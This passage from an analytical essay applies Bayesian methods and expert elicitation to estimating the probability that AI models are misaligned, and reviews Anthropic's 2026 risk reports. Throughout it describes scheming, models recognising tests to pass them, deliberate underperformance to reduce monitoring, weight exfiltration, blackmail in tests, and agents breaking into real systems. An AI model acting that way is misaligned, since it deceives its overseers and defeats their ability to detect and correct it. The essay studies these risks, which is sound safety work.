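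These answers also imply a 98.75% chance of no failure in 1,000 episodes, and the evaluator can check whether the expert accepts that prediction. If the expert finds it far too high, θ₀ isn't negligible after all, and the evaluator has to revise the model.

Experts can give distorted answers even to clear questions. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes experiments in which people on training courses judged the probability that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 2 million, and the probability that it exceeded 8 million. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, for both thresholds. Similarly, an expert who has just read that π is 25% will probably give a higher figure than one who has just read that it is 1%.

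The way a form divides up the possibilities also affects the answers. In a smaller experiment, people gave an average probability of 7.7% to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics, but a total of 10.4% when the form split that range in two. A questionnaire that lists five kinds of misalignment and one kind of sound model might raise π in the same way. People also find small probabilities hard to tell apart. When asked how long a taxi journey could take, their average upper limit was about 90 minutes, whether the first question asked for 95% confidence or near certainty. This is a problem for setting π, because an evaluator mainly wants to distinguish between values like 5% and 0.1%.

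### Two elicitation protocols

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a facilitator guides a group of experts as they share information and work towards a consensus (Gosling, 2018). An expert who knows of an unpublished failure can tell the others about it. But a senior or forceful member can dominate the group, and the search for agreement can make the result overconfident.

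Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, keeps the experts' judgements separate and scores them. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method in *Expert Elicitation*. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity they usually state a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall outside this range for about one question in ten. The analyst computes how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would have three or more true answers fall outside the range 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

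This probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. The analyst multiplies it by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product to weight the expert's answers. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Citation counts and colleagues' opinions were poor predictors of which experts would score that high. This is a reason not to give a researcher's estimate of π more weight merely because the researcher is prominent.

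Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. However, Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that performance weights did less well when tested on held-back questions.

Calibration questions are also hard to find for misalignment, because they should closely resemble the question of interest and nobody has a stock of confirmed cases among the largest models. An analyst could ask experts in how many of 20 runs the next release will tamper with a company's records, and learn the answer within weeks. An expert who predicts such results well understands something about current models, but might still be wrong about a model that hides its aims. Even for ordinary statistical models, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Prior Knowledge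 Elicitation* that usable methods for eliciting priors are still fairly far off.

### Published probabilities

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that a model would be a schemer, meaning that it performs well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He assumed that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans at its work. He also assumed that developers trained it with standard methods, first on prediction and then with human feedback on varied, long real-world tasks.

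Carlsmith's 25% is the probability of scheming in a model that meets his conditions, so an evaluator has to adjust it to get π for her own model. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that her model meets the conditions, and no chance of scheming if it doesn't. Scheming then contributes 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, to π, and she has to add the probability of systematic misalignment without scheming.

Wheaton argues for a figure at least 25 times lower in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Much of the disagreement is about whether training would give a model goals that extend beyond its current task. Wheaton argues that such goals compete with immediate reward, so training should push against them. Carlsmith accepts that this pressure exists, but points out that if behaving well in training is a good way to gain power, far more goals would lead a model to behave well through scheming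 than without it.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave separate figures at the beginning of 2024 for three ways in which misalignment could become a catastrophic problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reviews them about two years later:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Later reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training on prediction alone | 5–10% | 1–5%, because larger models have remained predictors without goals of their own |
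| Further training that favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Such personas have appeared, but so far only ones that are easy to detect |
| Extensive training on long tasks that reward influence over the world | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, because little training of this kind had happened yet |

Hubinger gives no combined figure, and the three probabilities can't just be added. If the problems are independent, the early estimates imply a 32–43% chance of at least one. If they tend to occur together, the chance could be as low as 20–25%. Each estimate is the probability that a problem causes catastrophe at all, and such a problem would affect many training runs at once. The estimates are therefore closer to the second expert's doubt about the whole recipe than to a separate chance of failure in each run.

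In the discussion of *thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, one researcher argues that if AIs were natural schemers, signs of it should appear even in training tasks that don't encourage rule-breaking. The researcher had heard of no such signs and became less worried as a result. How far this should lower π depends on how likely it is that such signs would appear and become public if models were scheming.

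### Track records

An evaluator who distrusts stated judgements could count earlier models instead. If she treats them and the new model as exchangeable, she can use the beta-binomial update with models in place of episodes. After *n* sound models, the probability that the next one is misaligned is

α/(α + β + *n*).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every probability of systematic misalignment from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After ten sound models, the expected probability under this prior is 1/12, or 8.3%. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Beta(0.1, 0.9), which starts with an expected probability of 10%, gives 0.9%. The highest of these estimates is about nine times the lowest, so the result still depends heavily on the prior after ten models.

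The count also depends on what qualifies as misaligned. Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models do sloppy work and overstate their results, though on difficult, hard-to-check tasks that make such behaviour more common and more visible. If an evaluator classed all ten earlier models as misaligned because of this behaviour, the uniform prior would give the next model an 11/12 probability of being misaligned.

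Past assessments might also have missed a misaligned model. If each had only a 50% chance of recognising one, the probability of ten clean results for a given π is (1 − π/2)¹⁰. With the uniform prior, the estimate for the next model then rises from 8.3% to about 17%.

The weakest assumption is that the models are exchangeable. If Hubinger is right that training on long real-world tasks is the most dangerous kind, ten models that received little of it are poor evidence about the first model to receive a lot.

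### Forecasts from training data

Training data might reveal such differences before anybody trains the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning (further training) a model on a dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning usually does. The datasets included deliberately faulty examples, harmless questions and answers, and ordinary training conversations with faulty examples mixed in. To find the answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of failure, with 20 attempts at each question.

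Their most accurate forecaster combines four pieces of information: how often this kind of failure arose in other runs, how coherently the dataset pushes the model towards it, how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour, and how often the model chose the bad answer before fine-tuning. An AI agent searches the dataset for harmful patterns and reports on them, another AI model scores the report, and a simple statistical formula turns the four values into a probability.

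In a test on the five most capable models and on new datasets, failures increased in about 22% of cases. Given one case with an increase and one without, the forecaster assigned the higher probability to the case with an increase 80% of the time. Leading AI models that made the forecast directly did so 48–65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. Someone who knew the overall rate and always answered 22% would have scored about 0.17, so the improvement is modest.

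These forecasts can't yet supply π for a new commercial model. The experiment covers fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. It excludes the first stage of training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Multiple-choice answers are also a weak substitute for behaviour in real work. The questions could still help with elicitation, because they have known answers and concern misalignment, as Cooke's method requires.

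### The posterior after a clean assessment

A developer normally assesses a model before release. Let *d* be the probability that the assessment would detect a systematically misaligned model, and assume that a sound model always passes. A misaligned model that passes has probability π(1 − *d*), and a sound one has probability 1 − π. By Bayes' rule, the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

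π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + 1 − π].

A clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − *d*. If π is 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9. A clean result lowers them to 1 to 90 (a probability of 0.011) if *d* is 0.9, but only to 1 to 18 (a probability of 0.053) if *d* is 0.5.

| Prior probability π | After a clean result, *d* = 0.9 | After a clean result, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Wheaton's upper limit) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
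| 4.5% (Jeffreys' prior, ten sound models) | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 8.3% (uniform prior, ten sound models) | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 25% (Carlsmith's figure, if his conditions hold) | 3.2% | 14.3% |

Researchers need separate evidence to estimate *d*. They can train "model organisms", which are deliberately misaligned models, and count how many an assessment catches. If it catches 18 of 20, *d* appears to be about 0.9. But researchers may be better at finding faults they know how to create than faults that arise by accident.

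The detection probability *d* also depends on θ₁. Suppose half of all misaligned models misbehave in 1% of episodes and the other half in 0.01%. A test of 300 episodes catches about 95% of the first kind and 3% of the second, so *d* is about 0.49. A misaligned model that passes the test is almost certainly of the second kind.

Now suppose that half of all misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, while the test always catches the other half. With π = 0.1, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to 5.3%. Repeating the test leaves the probability at 5.3%, even after ten clean results, because any misaligned model that passed once will pass again. An evaluator who treated the ten tests as independent would halve the odds of misalignment each time and arrive at a probability of about 0.01%.

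More generally, if a share *b* of misaligned models can never fail a test, repeating it can't reduce the odds below *b* times their starting value. A test with a different blind spot can reduce them further. If examining the model's internal calculations would catch half of the models that recognise the first test, a clean result lowers the probability from 5.3% to 2.7%. Hubinger expects such checks to be less vulnerable as models improve, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at not thinking about it.

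A track record can miss the same misalignment that a test misses. If the earlier models passed the same test as the new one, and that test detects only half of misaligned models, the uniform prior gives a probability of about 9% that the new model is misaligned after it passes, instead of the table's 4.3%.

### Arguments that fail together

Developers also rely on several safeguards at once, and on several arguments that a model is safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

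Even a small chance of a shared failure removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause defeats all ten techniques, and that they otherwise fail independently, at a rate that keeps each technique's total failure probability at 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is then about 5%, or 500 million times what it would be if all failures were independent.

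Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for aligning models against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training, namely learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having weaker systems supervise stronger ones, are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. These include early deception by the model and dangerous generalisation from training to new situations. Only one of the seven techniques, building a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, avoids the generalisation problem, but such a system would probably be much less useful. The comparison is exploratory and based on theoretical judgements, so it shows where failures might coincide but doesn't measure how often they do.

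*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same concern to evidence. It gives the example of ten research papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If all ten assume that the persona selection model is correct, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

For example, suppose that each paper would halve the odds of misalignment if its assumption is true. With π = 0.1, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of misalignment to about 0.01%. But suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would look equally reassuring whether or not the model was misaligned. The odds then fall only by a factor of about five, and the probability of misalignment is 2.2%, about 200 times higher. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would hardly change it.

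Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal such dependence. Suppose each of three papers is wrong with probability 1/2, the first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Then any two of the papers are independent, but all three are wrong with probability 1/4, rather than the 1/8 that full independence would give.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI agents do more of the research, because agents with the same weights and training tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred papers by copies of one model may therefore be little better evidence than one paper on any question where that model has a systematic error. This can happen even if the agents aren't scheming. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

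One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that represents each shared assumption as a separate uncertain quantity and links it to every result that depends on it. The evaluator then assigns a probability to each assumption once, and doubt about an assumption weakens all the results linked to it. But the network can include only the assumptions that somebody has noticed.

### Working with part of a prior

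An evaluator who can justify only some of the probabilities in a prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability. She states the beliefs she can justify, considers every complete prior consistent with them, and reports the one that gives the worst result after updating on the evidence.

After a clean assessment, an evaluator can put an upper limit on the posterior probability of misalignment without exact values for π and *d*, because the posterior rises with π and falls with *d*. If π is at most 20% and *d* is at least 0.5, the posterior is at most 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

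The method is more useful when nobody can justify a value for θ₁. Suppose the evaluator accepts that π is 10% and, for simplicity, that a sound model never misbehaves. After *n* clean test episodes, the probability that the next one misbehaves is

πθ₁(1 − θ₁)ⁿ / [1 − π + π(1 − θ₁)ⁿ].

The table gives the results after 1,000 clean episodes, in contexts like those of deployment.

| θ₁ | Model is misaligned | Next episode misbehaves | At least one failure in the next 30,000 |
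|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 1 in 21 million | 0.0005% |
| 0.001 | 3.9% | 1 in 25,000 | 3.9% |
| 0.00012 | 9.0% | 1 in 93,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.00001 | 9.9% | 1 in a million | 2.6% |

The risk for the next episode is highest when θ₁ is about 1/*n*. A model with a much higher rate would probably have failed the test, and one with a much lower rate is unlikely to fail in the next episode. Spreading belief over several values of θ₁ can't give a higher risk, because the result is a weighted average of the risks for single values. The evaluator can therefore report a risk of at most about 1 in 25,000 for the next episode without choosing a value for θ₁.

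The last column has a different worst case, a misaligned model that fails about once in 8,500 episodes. If the fleet will run 30 times as many episodes as the test, this model would probably pass the test and then fail in deployment. The chance of at least one failure could be as high as 8.7%, barely below the original 10%. Testing with far fewer episodes than the fleet will run therefore gives little protection when a single failure would be seriously harmful.

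The result is conservative only about what the evaluator leaves unspecified. It still depends on π, and it assumes that sound models never misbehave and that test episodes resemble deployment. The evaluator can relax the assumption about sound models by allowing them a small misbehaviour rate θ₀. If misaligned models may recognise the test, the worst case is a model that passes every test episode and misbehaves in every real one, so the 1,000 clean episodes give no protection.

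### Whether the numbers are too arbitrary to use

Critics can reasonably object that a probability of misalignment is too arbitrary to use in a calculation. Published figures run from under 1% to 25%, partly because they refer to different events. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns that on some topics nobody knows enough to make informed predictions. Colson and Cooke regard expert judgement as unsuitable when a field lacks relevant expertise and related measurements. Their ideal subject is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they have data from other organisms. Misalignment in current models has some of these features, since researchers can experiment on smaller models, but misalignment in much more capable models has fewer of them.

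The objection is not decisive, because an evaluator cannot forecast a fleet's behaviour without some prior. An evaluator who multiplies the failure probabilities of separate copies is already using one, which treats the copies as independent with a known failure rate. This prior is extreme because it puts all the probability on a single rate, so no run of failures can change the estimate.

The choice to assume independence is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the model rather than an opinion about the weights. *Elicitation from different perspectives* (2022) quotes an observation from a survey of the field that the boundary between the likelihood and the prior is ambiguous in a hierarchical model. A statement about how far dispositions vary between training runs can be treated as part of the likelihood or part of the prior, and it affects the forecast in the same way either way.

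Expressing the prior in words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* describes qualitative language as inadequate on its own, and an operator given verbal ratings like those in Anthropic's risk reports must still decide how much protection to use.

This reply rules out treating independence as a neutral default, but it doesn't establish a particular value of π. The evaluator can instead check whether a decision changes across the range of values that informed people defend. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million if the model is misaligned. It is worth buying if the probability of misalignment is above 2%. After a clean assessment with *d* = 0.5, an evaluator who started at 1% would decline it, while one who started at 4.5% or more would buy it. Better evidence about π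 or a better test could therefore change the decision. If the loss were $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%, and both evaluators would buy the safeguard.

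## The distinction in published risk reports

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argues separately about pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, so we can rewrite its argument as a mixture model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and the report covers the period up to 15 July. The argument is about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

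### Three sources of risk

Anthropic defines risk as the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have prevented what they can. It considers eight pathways to such harm. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later model, or copy its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic argues that these pathways are sufficient (Claim 7) and rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low (Claim 8). It divides the remaining risk into three terms, for known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. "Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the pathways. Each term is a product:

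probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented.

Anthropic rates these factors in words:

| Source of risk | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, allowing for the chance that there is none | Likely |

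Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, which is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the factors. He also rejects Claim 7. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it deals with each, so success on that list is weak evidence about dangers nobody thought to include.

### The same argument as a mixture

Pervasive misalignment is a rare state of the weights that training produces with probability π. Every copy then misbehaves at a high rate, θ₁. In context-dependent misalignment, training gives the weights a trigger with probability κ, and a share τ of contexts set it off. As in the triggered model, all copies share the trigger and only their contexts differ. Known misalignment occurs at a rate θ₀, which evaluators can measure.

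If every episode draws its own context and a trigger always works, the probability of *k* misbehaving episodes is approximately

P(*k*) = π B(*k*, θ₁) + (1 − π)κ B(*k*, θ₀ + τ) + (1 − π)(1 − κ) B(*k*, θ₀),

where B(*k*, θ) is the binomial probability of *k* failures at rate θ. The next table uses invented values for a fleet that runs 30,000 episodes.

| Source | Probability that the weights have it | Misbehaving episodes if they do | Contribution to the average |
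|---|---|---|---|
| Known (θ₀ = 1 in 10,000) | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Context-dependent (τ = 1 in 3,000) | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Pervasive (θ₁ = 1 in 10) | 0.5% | 3,000 | 15 |

The average is 20 misbehaving episodes, but the fleet will probably have about three, with a 20% chance of about 13 and a 0.5% chance of about 3,000. If the operator runs the episodes in 30 batches of 1,000, with one context per batch, triggers still cause an average of 2 misbehaving episodes. But a trigger now has a 0.2% chance of affecting a whole batch, which raises the chance of at least 100 misbehaving episodes from 0.5% to 0.7%.

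A fleet calculation therefore needs five quantities (π, κ, τ, θ₀ and θ₁), the number of episodes, and the number of copies that share a context. It also needs the harm for each possible number of failures, and the chance that safeguards miss several attempts for the same reason. Anthropic's ratings do not cover batches, and they describe the harm from a source with one word, regardless of how many copies misbehave.

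With two sets of weights, the overall chance of misalignment also depends on how correlated their misalignment is, which is unknown. If Mythos 5 and Model 2 each have a 0.5% chance of pervasive misalignment, the chance that at least one has it is 0.5% if they are always misaligned together and about 1% if their misalignment is independent.

### Putting numbers on the words

Anthropic gave some indication of what it means by harm in February and April, when it said it was concerned with actions that greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. We can treat an increase of that size as one harmful event, and the middle factor as the chance of such an event if no safeguard intervenes. The following values are again only illustrative.

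| Source | Probability | Chance of the event | Not prevented | Risk per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.05% | 10% | 50 |
| Context-dependent | 20% | 0.5% | 10% | 100 |
| Pervasive | 0.5% | 20% | 40% | 400 |
| Total | | | | 550 |

The total is about 1 in 1,800, and the pervasive term contributes most of it even though that term has by far the lowest probability. Reading "very unlikely" as 0.05% lowers the total to 190 per million, and reading it as 5% raises the total to 4,150 per million, so two readers could accept every verbal rating and still disagree about the risk by a factor of more than 20. By contrast, doubling the probability of a hidden trigger adds only 100 per million.

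### Why pervasive misalignment is rated very unlikely

Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating with four arguments, each stated with less confidence than the rating. It judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on either experience with earlier models or the alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" based on either experiments with deliberately harmful training or the way it trained these particular models. Together, the four arguments could justify "very unlikely", but only if each adds evidence that the others lack.

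The argument from earlier models assumes that they are roughly exchangeable with the new ones. The earlier models went through similar training, and months of heavy use revealed no severe pervasive misalignment in them. In April, Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because Claude Mythos Preview was a larger advance over its predecessor than earlier releases had been. Whether Model 2 is a large step depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it is only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, about a month of ordinary progress, but scores 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, which would make the old models poor evidence about the new ones.

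The training experiments show that researchers can produce pervasively misaligned models, but that the resulting misbehaviour is easy to notice. By April, Anthropic had also found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4. In August, Anthropic was less confident in this line of argument because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was a large failure that nobody had engineered.

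The April update explains what Anthropic looks for in the training process. Training might reward misbehaviour directly, or reward a minor fault that develops into something worse, and either should leave signs in the training tasks or data. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched for tasks that encourage a model to pursue broad goals in the world or to gain power as a means to success, and found none that scored highly on both. It also checked for tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and found and fixed many problems but missed others. Such searches would miss some sources of misalignment altogether. A model may keep a bad habit from its first stage of training, and Anthropic believes this is why Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests. A model may also learn a bad habit from data that look harmless item by item, or behave well to conceal its aims.

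The last argument rests on the alignment assessment. Anthropic says that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it does so much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The update to π depends on the probability of detection for misaligned models. He also worries that a developer who knows what the assessment will measure may shape the model to do well on it, even without training on the test. Claude's own review, which Anthropic included in the report, raises the same concern. Mowshowitz still accepts the rating, because he thinks somebody would probably have noticed a pervasive fault.

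### Why confidence is lower for context-dependent misalignment

The argument about context-dependent misalignment uses the same four kinds of evidence, but they are weaker there because good behaviour in common contexts is little evidence of good behaviour in rare ones. Anthropic therefore adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument is about whether a model could cause harm, so it would still apply if the weights contained a trigger.

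In April, Anthropic saw no reason to expect context-dependent misalignment to be strategic or consistent across contexts. It saw the main danger in contexts that both trigger misbehaviour and offer a good opportunity for harm, which it expected to be rare but possible. Their frequency depends on whether triggers and opportunities are related. If one context in 10,000 contains a trigger and one in 1,000 offers a serious opportunity, and the two are unrelated, they coincide in one context in ten million. A fleet running a million episodes then has about a 10% chance of encountering such a context. But if the opportunity is part of what triggers the misbehaviour, every trigger may come with an opportunity, and the same fleet would encounter about 100 such contexts.

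Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's conclusion is probably right but finds the argument weak, because it rests mostly on the company's experience. He is also sceptical of Claim 5, that a model attempting serious harm would probably try more than once and be caught at least once. Dangerous misbehaviour might look like the milder kinds that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. In a mixture model, an observation that is equally likely under two classes doesn't help distinguish them, however often it recurs. If one agent bypasses a restriction to finish its task and another does so for a hidden purpose, an employee may notice both and treat both as the same known problem.

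### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. It isn't a factor in any of the three products, but it supports several of them. The clean records of earlier models and the clean assessment are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have been detected, and the safeguards would also be weaker against a model that could hide its misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

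The evidence for it is that models perform poorly when they try to reason without writing it down, omit relevant thoughts from their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or choose rare moments to act. Mowshowitz points out that these results come from tests, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test. Anthropic shares part of this concern. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports the company's warnings that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, and might deliberately underperform to improve their chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

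Because two factors depend on Claim 1, multiplying their separate averages can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, the chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment is 2%, and safeguards prevent none of the harm. If they don't, the chance is 0.125%, and safeguards prevent three quarters of the harm. On average, the probability of misalignment is 0.5% and safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm, as in the earlier table.

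But the product needs the unprevented share in the cases where pervasive misalignment exists. In those cases, the model has covert capabilities with probability

(0.2 × 0.02) / 0.005 = 80%,

so the unprevented share is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 85%. The pervasive term rises from 400 to 850 per million, and the total from 550 to 1,000, although neither average has changed.

Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Claim 6 without the arithmetic. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He disagrees, because Anthropic's failure to detect such misalignment would be a sign that it had badly misunderstood its models.

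Even if Claim 1 is true, a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a model is aligned unless someone has looked for them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that one of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic reported that the fourth incident happened in January but came to light only in August. Mythos 5 hadn't hidden its thinking. It recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. The incident is therefore compatible with Claim 1.

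### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk have changed little in wording, while the models have changed a great deal:

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
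| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) describes Bowman's talk on the project as covering six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. The June rating comes from a system card whose summary first gave the risk as "low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text.

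The ratings don't all cover the same risk. In February, Anthropic considered models that persistently pursue dangerous goals, models that do so only in some situations, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. The causes of these correspond roughly to the weights, the context and chance. The April update and the August report excluded innocent mistakes. The April update also excluded harm through outside organisations, because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. The August rating is higher than February's even though it covers fewer causes.

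The increase in April was due to a more capable model that worked with more autonomy. Anthropic then estimated separately whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. The August decomposition keeps that division and also splits the attempts by how widespread the misalignment is.

Anthropic made the change in August because it was uncertain about the argument itself. According to Mowshowitz, the claims together imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its assessment to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates those disclosures to 30 July and 4 August, after the period the report covers but before its publication.

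A small chance that the whole argument is unsound can add more risk than the argument itself estimates. The first illustrative total is 0.055%, but if there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the true risk is 2%, the overall figure rises to about 0.15%. The incidents occurred in an unusual kind of test, so they are stronger evidence of context-dependent misbehaviour than of a pervasive fault. But they also showed that Anthropic could overlook serious misbehaviour for months, which weakens the evidence for all three terms.

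Mowshowitz supports the "low" rating and adds that Claim 8 requires it anyway. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low rather than very low, a total that includes it can't be very low.

### Other developers and outside reviews

OpenAI publishes a safety report with each major launch, according to David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports before he resigned in protest. Mowshowitz reproduces his account in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The general frameworks that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind published in 2025 were organised mainly around capabilities. OpenAI's framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also included levels of reasoning ability at which the company could no longer rule out a model undermining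 human control.

Google DeepMind's levels are closest to Anthropic's Claim 1, because they concern a model's ability to undermine oversight. All copies of a model share this ability, so one threshold can apply to all of them. But a capability threshold doesn't give the probability that training has produced a model inclined to use the ability, or distinguish a model that would use it in every context from one that would use it only in some.

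Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover an incident that the developer missed, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

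METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the report, on the risk that AI greatly accelerates research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
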